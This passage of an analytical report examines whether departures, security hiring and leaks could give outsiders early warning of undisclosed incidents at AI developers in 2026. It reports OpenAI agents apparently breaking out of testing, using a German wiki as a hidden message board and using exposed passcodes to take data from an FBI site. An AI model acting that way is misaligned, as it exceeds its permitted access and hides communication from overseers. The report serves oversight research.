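The Hugging Face breach can't explain the first three exits, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the breach until ten days after the news about Heidecke. Achiam announced his departure the day before the main attack began. One internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the leaders who responded to a related server failure on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, so they are very unlikely to have resigned over it.

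The wiki is a more plausible cause of the departures. Visitors from OpenAI probably found it on 21 June, and Achiam and Heidecke announced or confirmed their exits within three weeks of that date. The head of safety systems is also one of the people most likely to have heard about it.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the two exits. Gizmodo's rough list of safety leaders who had left OpenAI includes three departures between May 2024 and June 2026, or about one every nine months. At that rate, the probability of two independent exits in a given month is about 0.6%.

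But the two exits had a shared background that began well before the wiki. Early in the year, OpenAI had disbanded Achiam's mission alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became chief futurist, a post with no power to review products before launch. He said he had long considered leaving and could now pursue the same mission outside a leading AI company, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, published by the Chinese outlet Yicai. He also stayed until the end of July, which doesn't suggest a sudden break.

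Heidecke left as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single vice-president, Mia Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Wired that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. A company might make the same change after finding its agents loose on a website, but this reorganisation probably took more than 19 days to plan. Gizmodo found no direct evidence for a darker explanation.

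Simo's case is the clearest. In April, before the agents had posted anything on the wiki, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that she was taking medical leave for a relapse of a chronic condition. In July she said her recovery would take much longer than she had expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). A simple count of senior departures would have included her.

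Between 21 June and 20 July, two safety leaders left while OpenAI was probably hiding an incident. As with the delay to Astra, the known causes are enough to explain the departures.

#### After the breach became public

The August departures are weaker evidence, because anyone who left after 21 July could have been reacting to public news. Bakalar's is the closest to an exception. She was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, and had joined less than a year earlier. The *Financial Times* revealed on 10 August that she had already left, so she may have decided to leave before the breach was public. When someone leaves quietly, outsiders can't be sure of the date, which they need to test whether an incident could have caused the departure.

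The business executives had other likely reasons to leave. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and its president, Greg Brockman, was building a new leadership team to compete with Anthropic for business customers. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes one source who thought OpenAI was removing weak performers and should have done so sooner. That could explain why OpenAI replaced its head of revenue, but it doesn't obviously apply to an ethicist. Lightcap had worked at OpenAI for eight years, had moved to special projects in April and said he had been thinking about other things for months. He planned to stay a few more weeks.

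Press coverage made the departures look closer together than they were. In mid-August, Axios listed the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist alongside Lightcap, although Achiam and Heidecke had announced their exits a month earlier. Each new departure gives reporters a reason to mention earlier ones again, so a reader can easily count the same person several times.

#### The Preparedness team

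OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, saying the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story and concluded that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

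The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different people were responsible for different risks, so the dispute is mostly about whether those people still formed a team. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) treats the timing as suspicious because the split came only weeks after the breach. But it also gives a good argument for spreading the work out, since a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. The slowdown of Astra in August suggests that somebody at OpenAI could still stop a model.

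Even if the original report was right, this reorganisation could not have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had admitted on 21 July. The wiki was still secret, but the breach is the more obvious reason to reorganise a team that assesses dangerous models. Outsiders also sometimes cannot be sure that a reported signal is real. Anyone who added "safety team disbanded" to a list of warning signs in mid-August would have had to decide within days whether to remove it.

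### Google's seven weeks

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in the second week of August, about two weeks into Google's probable silence over its Gemini breaches. Few departures during a known silence are likely to be more prominent.

It is still weak evidence, because a large company normally needs more than two weeks to arrange a change of chief executive, and a fault at a testing vendor would be a strange reason for one. DeepMind's low ratio of hires to leavers in the same quarter is also weak evidence, since the ratio had been much higher three years earlier and fell for reasons that can't include a breach in May 2026. It would be more useful to know whether the security or evaluation staff who dealt with the breaches left at an unusually high rate in August and September, but nobody seems to have published those numbers.

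### Departures in early 2026

Several groups of employees left other developers in the first two months of 2026. None of these departures is known to be linked to an undisclosed incident, so they give some idea of what a false alarm looks like.

#### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost at least five people within a week in January. Three of them, including the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) said the departures had more to do with money than anything else, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman also point to the start-up's limited supply of chips and unclear product plans.

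This cluster is easy to explain by where the staff went, but the companies still disagreed about why Zoph left. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo, who hired him, told OpenAI's staff that he had been dismissed after telling Murati he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Outsiders could not tell who was right, or whether to count Zoph as someone who quit. He left OpenAI again in June, after five months.

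#### xAI

In February, co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left Elon Musk's company xAI within about a day of each other. Half of its founders had then left, and at least five other employees announced their exits that week. CNN reports that Musk attributed the departures to a reorganisation meant to speed up growth. xAI was also merging with his rocket company, SpaceX. According to Tech Brew (2026), Wu and Ba posted friendly farewells, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

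xAI did have a serious safety failure at about this time. Its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of women and children without consent for weeks before staff stopped it. But users had seen the images and the scandal was already public, so the departures told outsiders nothing new about it. A merger can easily produce seven exits in a week without any scandal.

#### Public warnings

Other people who left that week gave warnings. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, published an essay in the *New York Times* about her "deep reservations" over the company's advertising plans. Her reason was specific enough to show outsiders that she objected to a business decision, and she gave no sign of a hidden breach.

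Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, was much less specific. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't say why he was leaving. Anthropic had not yet discovered its January breach when he resigned, though someone looking back from September could have linked his exit to it.

His letter fits better with a policy dispute. Two weeks later, the company dropped its commitment to pause development, though there is no evidence that this was why he resigned. A resignation letter this vague can easily match any incident that later comes to light.

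CNN described these exits together as part of a wave. Grouping departures from several companies is a mistake when trying to detect an incident, because an incident at Anthropic would not make xAI's co-founders resign. The exception is when the companies share a possible cause, such as a common testing vendor.

### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known loss of safety staff happened two years earlier, at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, and that only about 16 remained by August.

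At OpenAI's usual rate of 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose three or four people in eight months. The probability of losing 14 by chance is well below 1 in 10,000, so something was clearly driving people out.

The employees who left said they did so because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish research about risks, and said that the removal of three safety-minded board members in November 2023 was decisive for him. He said that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

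People can therefore decide separately to leave without their decisions being statistically independent, because they are all responding to the same conditions. The departures were strong evidence that something was wrong between OpenAI and its safety staff, and an outsider could have learned a good deal from them about whether the company might be slow to listen to warnings. They were weak evidence of any particular event, such as a model escaping.

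### Departures and corporate misconduct

Researchers on corporate fraud have much larger samples and can compare when people left with when the public learned of the problem. Most of the evidence concerns people who left after the disclosure.

Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2006), in *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting*, studied companies that announced in 1997 or 1998 that they had to correct earlier accounts. Within two years, 60% of them had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of companies matched by age, size and industry. But the study counted only departures after the announcement, so it measures the punishment for a known problem and can't be used to detect a hidden one.

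*The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% of them had lost their jobs, and the companies had explicitly fired most of them. Everyone in the sample had been caught, so the figure doesn't show how many managers leave companies where nothing is wrong.

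Not every study finds that fraud leads to more departures. In *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud* (1999), Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff found somewhat higher turnover among senior managers and directors at companies that had committed fraud, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for other differences between the companies. Troubled businesses lose managers even without fraud, and they may be more likely to commit it.

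Ordinary employees also seem to leave late. Choi and Gipper (2024), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, used US census records and enforcement cases to compare companies that committed fraud with similar companies. The fraudulent companies added staff faster during the fraud and lost staff much faster after it ended. An outsider watching headcount during the fraud would have seen what looked like a thriving business. Fast hiring at a frontier developer could be falsely reassuring in the same way.

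The main evidence that departures can give early warning comes from company boards. In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz examined unexpected departures of independent directors, who are board members that don't work for the company. After these departures, companies were more likely to correct their accounts, suffer an extreme fall in their share price and face a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud. One explanation is that directors who expect bad news leave early to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work.

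Independent directors hear about problems early, and they usually have other work and a reputation to lose. Senior safety researchers at AI developers are in a similar position, since they can find another job quickly and may not want their names attached to a cover-up. One unexpected exit by such a researcher could therefore be more informative than a larger group of departures among sales or product staff. The directors also chose to leave, whereas a dismissal, such as OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026, is the company's decision and needs a different explanation.

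## Surges in security hiring

A developer that finds an intruder in its network, or a model outside its test environment, may decide that it has too few people to prevent a repeat. It usually has to advertise the new jobs, and anyone can read the adverts. But hiring takes time, and frontier developers have been recruiting security staff quickly for reasons mostly unrelated to any single incident.

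### From an incident to an advert

In the first days after an incident, a company relies mostly on its existing staff, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. It can also bring in an outside firm to investigate, which produces no job advert. New jobs come later, once a review has found which skills the company lacks. A manager then has to get the extra salaries approved, agree on a job description and post the advert. Interviews, an offer and the new employee's notice period follow.

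The workforce-data company Revelio Labs estimates in *How Do Data Breaches Impact Hiring?* that companies generally need two to three quarters to expand an IT security team, because so many employers want the same people. Job adverts could have appeared during the longer silences of 2026, but few new employees would have started work before the public learned of the incidents.

### What outsiders can count

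The simplest source is the developer's own careers page. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) read AI companies' careers pages in early March for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. From 15 adverts, they inferred that OpenAI was probably building a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip, so adverts can reveal plans that a company hasn't announced. The two researchers warn, however, that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

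A careers page shows only current vacancies, so detecting a surge requires old copies. Web archives save pages on irregular dates and miss adverts that opened and closed in between. Job-market databases collect adverts from thousands of sites and filter out duplicates, with imperfect results, and their counts can differ widely. The AI company Veritone counted 656 open roles at OpenAI and 439 at Anthropic at the end of March 2026. On 2 May, gentic.news' *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) listed 64 at OpenAI and 178 at Anthropic. Switching from one tracker to the other would make it look as if OpenAI had closed 90% of its vacancies in a month. Epoch AI's figures support the higher count, since OpenAI's 21 chip-design adverts made up 3% of its list, which implies about 700 in total.

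A reposted advert can look like a new job, and an old advert may not be for a real job. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) points out that an extra advert costs an employer almost nothing. It cites a 2022 survey in which hiring managers planned to fill only 16% of their posted jobs within a month. An advert that stays up for half a year might mean that the company isn't really hiring, or that it can't find anyone good enough, which is quite likely for specialised security posts.

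Other hires never appear in the adverts. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) notes that its figures leave out roles that employers don't advertise online, which probably include many senior ones. A developer could also double its security workforce without posting anything by using contractors, who usually work for another company. For reasons like these, *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) treats adverts as a sign of what employers want rather than a measure of whom they employ.

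Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn record people who have changed jobs, including some who never answered an advert. But people update their profiles late and describe their work vaguely. Someone who starts in August may not update a profile until November, so the August total keeps growing after the month ends. A surge is therefore easier to see in retrospect than at the time.

### Hiring after known breaches

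The best evidence on how breaches affect hiring comes from *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022). They matched US data breaches from 2010 to 2019 with a database of about 200 million online job adverts, which gave them a sample of 1,435 organisations that had announced a breach and 87,628 that had not. They measured how each breached organisation's advertising changed between the six months before its first announcement and the six months after, and compared this with the change at the other organisations over the same period. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, which matter because the breached organisations were much larger.

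Breached organisations posted at least one cybersecurity job in about 25% of months, counting months before and after the breach.

| Breaches or period | Change in the monthly probability of posting a cybersecurity job |
|---|---|
| All breaches, six months after the announcement | +2.1 percentage points |
| Quarter before the announcement | +0.4 (could easily be chance) |
| First quarter after | +1.3 |
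| Second quarter after | +3.4 |
| Hacking, malware and card fraud | +3.6 |
| Lost or stolen documents and devices | +1.1 (could easily be chance) |
| Breaches with heavy press coverage | +6.6 |

Breaches have a real but small overall effect on security hiring. Breached organisations also became more likely, by the same amount, to advertise for lawyers and public-relations staff, but no more likely to advertise unrelated jobs. Advertising barely changed until the third month after the announcement. Bana and colleagues suggest that companies need this time to decide on a response and post the adverts.

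Press coverage made the biggest difference, and an undisclosed incident has none, so the effect of 6.6 points is the wrong one to expect. The quarter before the announcement is a closer match, because some organisations had presumably discovered their breach by then and were preparing to announce it. The researchers found no clear rise in that quarter. Most of these organisations must have kept quiet only briefly, though, since nearly all US states required an announcement within 60 days, so the study can't show what a company does if it keeps quiet for half a year.

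A frontier developer might also react more strongly than the average organisation in the sample, because it loses its own most valuable property when its model weights leak. When a company loses its customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers, so the company has less reason to spend money on preventing a repeat.

#### From hiring back to a breach

The study examines hiring after known breaches. Inferring a breach from a surge in security hiring also requires knowing how often such surges happen without a breach.

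Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 quarters, security hiring surges in 3 of the 10 quarters with an undisclosed incident. If growth and new budgets also cause a surge in 18 of the other 90, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a surge raises the probability of an incident from 10% to about 14%. If only 3 of the other 90 have a surge, the probability rises to 50% because there are fewer false alarms.

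The study's averages suggest that false alarms are common. Organisations posted 31% more cybersecurity adverts in the six months after a breach than in the six months before. But they also posted 26% more adverts overall, so cybersecurity's share rose only from 2.26% to 2.35%. Compared with organisations that had no breach, the increase was about 0.4 cybersecurity adverts a month on a base of 3.7, or 11%.

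An 11% rise would be nearly impossible to see at a single company. If a developer posts 20 security adverts in an average month, the rise would add about two, while chance alone would typically move the count by four or five. The study mostly measured whether a company posted any security job at all, which would not help here because a large developer probably posts at least one every month.

The comparison group is also flawed. Bana and colleagues acknowledge that most breaches remain undetected or unreported, so some of the 87,628 "never breached" organisations must have had one. The study therefore counts organisations that knew of a breach and said nothing, which are the cases that matter here, as having had none.

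Revelio Labs studied 48 of the largest breaches over a ten-year period and also found that companies generally hired security staff afterwards. Just before a breach, the number of security positions tended to fall. A shrinking security team could be a warning that a company is becoming easier to attack, but it isn't evidence that an attack has happened. Revelio doesn't report what happened at similar companies without a breach, and it sells workforce data, so its evidence is weaker than the larger study's.

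### Security recruitment at AI developers

Frontier developers have been hiring more people to protect their secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives Revelio figures that Reuters compiled. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026.

The general market can't explain a surge in security hiring at an AI developer, since US cybersecurity job postings fell by 26% in 2026 to a four-year low (Coker, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*). However, several causes common to AI developers can produce such a surge.

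Company growth may account for much of the rise in security hiring. By Veritone's count, open roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about half in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing that fast could easily more than double its counterintelligence hiring in a year without giving security a higher priority.

Fear of espionage is the best-documented cause of surges in security hiring. In August 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles, watching its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its most advanced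 AI work.

Espionage isn't always an innocent explanation for a surge in security hiring, because a spy inside the company is itself an internal incident. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and police arrested one of its engineers. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers thought the case showed a need for tighter controls on what employees can see. OpenAI might have hired investigators because of the device or to deal with an older weakness, and a yearly hiring total can't distinguish between these reasons. Some of its staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

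Developers also need more people to guard against misuse as their models become more dangerous. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 15 July that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic was probably still keeping quiet about its contractor breach. But it had revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May, and its models were becoming more capable, so a secret incident was hardly needed to explain the adverts.

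New legal duties also create security work. A developer that has to report serious breaches to regulators within days needs people who can find and investigate them quickly. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) examines whether stronger data-protection law and enforcement affect how companies in Britain hire for cybersecurity.

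A share listing adds to the pressure, because the company wants to reassure investors before it lists and is subject to the US disclosure rule for cybersecurity incidents afterward. Anthropic listed its shares in mid-November 2026. In its filing, it warned that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts.

#### Reading the adverts themselves

The wording of job adverts may be more useful than their number. If a model had escaped from a test, the developer would probably look for engineers who isolate test environments and monitor agents. The Revelio figures cover counterintelligence, so they probably exclude most of those posts.

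Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) compares two OpenAI job adverts. In early 2024 the company wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, for $140,000 to $275,000 a year. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, for $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator would look for threats from employees, outside attackers and suppliers before they caused harm, and check the company's hardware, software and vendors.

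The advert's mention of suppliers may be a consequence of the fault at Irregular, the testing vendor, but checking suppliers is a normal part of corporate security. The fault was also already public when the advert appeared, so the advert could not have given early warning of it.

A new employee's previous employer or job title can also mislead. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI appointed Dali Rajic, the president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, as chief revenue officer, replacing Denise Dresser. The Hugging Face breach was less than a month old and the German wiki was still secret, so a program that sorted new employees by their last employer could easily have flagged him as a security hire. *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Rajic's first major appointment was a head of worldwide sales. The opposite mistake, overlooking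 a hire who does security work, is harder to catch, because an engineer hired to rebuild a company's test environments may have the title "research engineer".

### Did security adverts rise before the 2026 disclosures?

Nobody appears to have published the data needed to answer this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The Revelio totals are yearly and don't cover Google or Meta. Denain and Hutcheson reported the shares of sales and research jobs in March, but not the share of security jobs.

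The known dates make a rise in security hiring unlikely in most cases. Organisations in the larger study took three months after the announcement to react, and even developers that knew of an incident usually kept quiet for less time than that. The main exception is the contractor breach at Anthropic, which the company probably kept quiet for three months or more.

Researchers could test this with archived careers pages from January 2025 onwards. They would count new security adverts each week, using job reference numbers to avoid counting reposts twice. They would count containment and monitoring jobs separately from counterintelligence jobs. Dividing each count by the total number of new adverts would remove the effect of company growth. Researchers could then compare the weeks when a developer is known to have stayed silent about an incident with its other weeks, and with developers that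 had no known incident to hide. Each count would have to stop on the day the developer first disclosed a related incident. Sales adverts would be a useful check, because a breach shouldn't affect them.

Google's seven weeks would be a poor test of this signal, although they are among the cleanest for others. Seven weeks is probably too short for an incident to produce many adverts, and Google's central security teams may do work that a smaller developer would have to hire for. A rise could also be due to chance. If a developer usually posts 20 security adverts a month, or about 32 in seven weeks, the seven-week count would have to reach about 43, a third more than usual, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

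## Leaked and anonymous employee accounts

Job adverts, resignations and late releases show only that something at a developer has changed. An employee who talks to a reporter can say what happened, when, and to which system. The reporter can then check the claim by asking the company about it, looking for a second source, or searching for direct traces such as server logs. Even a false leak has some value, because outsiders can eventually find out that it was false.

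A leak can also come earlier, since one worried engineer can talk before management has decided anything.

Leaks are rare, though. In the invented example, 10 of 100 quarters contain an undisclosed incident. Suppose someone leaks a specific account of the incident in 2 of those 10 quarters and a false account in 1 of the other 90. A leak then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability of an incident from 10% to 67%. The absence of a leak lowers it only to about 8%, because 8 of the 97 quarters without a leak contain an incident.

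### Grading an account

Reporters usually know who their sources are. Readers don't, so they have to judge the account by what the reporter publishes about it.

First-hand knowledge matters most when the claim is technical. "People familiar with the matter" could mean the engineer who ran the test or a former colleague who heard about it from someone else, so a story is stronger evidence when it explains how the source knows.

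Detailed accounts are easier to check. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had made only one specific complaint to the *New York Times*. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged that it had tested the model on users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved the test. The complaint was largely right, even though it was second-hand. The broader charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" was much harder to check.

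Documents such as internal messages or logs are stronger evidence than memory, although a leaker can quote them selectively. Leaking them is also risky, because a developer can often see who opened a file.

Several sources are better than one only if they learned of the incident separately. Two people who heard the same explanation at a meeting may repeat the same mistake.

A leaker's motive could be concern for the public, anger at a manager or a job offer from a rival. Knowing the motive helps readers guess what the account leaves out, but it is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Dismissed employees and company spokespeople, for example, both have reason to omit their own side's mistakes.

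### The leak about the German wiki

Reuters broke the story of the German wiki on 4 September 2026. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter relied mainly on outside researchers for their account of what the agents had done, and on two people familiar with the matter for what OpenAI knew. Those two people said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

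OpenAI's first response suggested that it already knew about the wiki. A spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, but also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. A company that had never heard of the wiki would probably have said so. The only claim OpenAI flatly denied was that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The next day it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

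| Claim | Who made it | OpenAI's response | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over the wiki | The researchers and two people familiar with the matter | Confirmed | The wiki's edit history |
| Officials had known for weeks | The same two people | Did not say when it learned | Visits from OpenAI-related addresses from 21 June |
| Legal advisers resisted a wider investigation | Four people familiar with the matter | Denied | None |
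| The agents' tampering amounted to attempted hacking | Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London | Disputed | The agents' own posts |

The claim that officials had known for weeks is probably true, since the visitor log supports it and OpenAI has not denied it. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI answered a letter from members of Congress on 31 August without mentioning the wiki, although Mowshowitz thinks one of their questions clearly covered it. He calls this a cover-up, which is fair if the people who wrote the answer knew about the wiki, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

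The dispute over the lawyers is harder to settle. The four people described resistance to widening the investigation, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation of "the incident". A lawyer who advised colleagues to keep the investigation narrow might honestly deny having discouraged it. Four sources are more than most leaks have, but no published document shows who is right.

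Other outlets can also add to a claim when they repeat it. Nolan wrote that unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. The Reuters story did not identify its sources as employees or mention any such pressure. Anyone assessing a leak should therefore check the original report.

This leak gave no early warning because it appeared in the same story as the researchers' findings. It was still useful because the wiki's records showed what the agents had done but gave only hints of how long OpenAI had known.

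#### A hint of more incidents

Another employee did mention incidents before they were disclosed. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee gave no dates or details, so nobody could yet check the remark against a particular event.

The remark was right. On the day of Blumenthal's letter, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more activity by OpenAI's agents. The agents had collected passcodes exposed on the open web and used them to take data from an FBI crime-statistics site. By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents. In November the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents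 more than 80 times during testing. The two totals may differ partly because they count different things.

Of the known leaks of 2026, the employee's remark came closest to being a successful early warning. Employees do not appear to have leaked the Hugging Face breach or any of Anthropic's incidents before the companies disclosed them. Google's breaches may be an exception, because a press report came out before the company confirmed them.

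### Two earlier leaks from OpenAI

#### The 2023 intrusion

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. Two people familiar with the incident said the hacker had copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not make it public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

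The account of the intrusion at OpenAI was specific, came from more than one person and described an event that hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted. OpenAI did not dispute that the intrusion had happened. A spokeswoman said the company had dealt with it and told the board, but disagreed with former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's description of its security. Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, and OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it.

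OpenAI's whole staff could have known about the intrusion from April 2023, yet the press took about fifteen months to report it. Most of the 2026 incidents went undisclosed for a much shorter time, and probably far fewer people knew about them. A few weeks without a leak is therefore very little reassurance.

#### The "Q*" letter

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. Two people familiar with the matter said the letter warned of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough, because its model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to questions.

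Reuters reported that OpenAI, in an internal message to staff, had acknowledged both the Q* project and a letter, and Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak". But *The Verge* quoted a person who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in Altman's dismissal. A law firm's review later concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

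So the sources could have been right that the project and the letter existed but wrong about what they meant. Q* reportedly led to OpenAI's later reasoning models, which turned out to be very important, but that doesn't show that the letter influenced the board or that the 2023 version was dangerous. A new capability also isn't an internal incident, so an outsider who took the story as evidence of one would have raised a false alarm.

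### How often insiders are right

These cases are too few to estimate how often such accounts are accurate, and they are famous partly because much of what the sources said turned out to be true. Research on corporate misconduct covers many more cases.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors, the media or the SEC did. In health care, where employees can receive part of the money the government recovers, they revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that many employees know about a fraud but say nothing unless they have a strong reason to speak. There is no comparable reward specifically for reporting AI incidents.

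The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it shows how often employees revealed them but not how often employees' accusations were correct.

Data from company hotlines give a better idea of how accurate employee reports are. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of organisations, publishes yearly figures on the share of reports that investigators substantiate, meaning that they find the allegation at least partly correct. In recent editions, the typical organisation substantiated between 40% and 46% of its reports. The rate was roughly half for named reports and about a third for anonymous ones.

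This gap may arise because investigators can't easily ask people who report anonymously for a missing date or document, and many never return to answer questions. It doesn't necessarily mean that anonymous reporters are less honest. An anonymous source in a newspaper is more like a named hotline reporter, because the journalist usually knows who the source is and can call back.

First-hand knowledge may also matter less than it seems. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed NAVEX's records and found that companies were nearly 50% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. This may be because first-hand reports include more personal disputes with a manager, where it is one person's word against another's. An outsider should still prefer the account of an engineer who saw the logs, but shouldn't dismiss that of a colleague who only heard about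 them.

These percentages don't measure how likely a leak about an AI incident is to be true. Most hotline reports concern ordinary workplace problems, and the company investigates itself. "Unsubstantiated" often means that investigators found too little evidence either way. Reporters reject some tips before publication, which should make published leaks more reliable than raw reports. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI developers.

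### Why employees keep quiet

Employees who speak up often face retaliation. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees whose names became known said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

The best-known obstacle at AI developers was a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Platformer reported that the company was removing some of the more onerous terms from its agreements.

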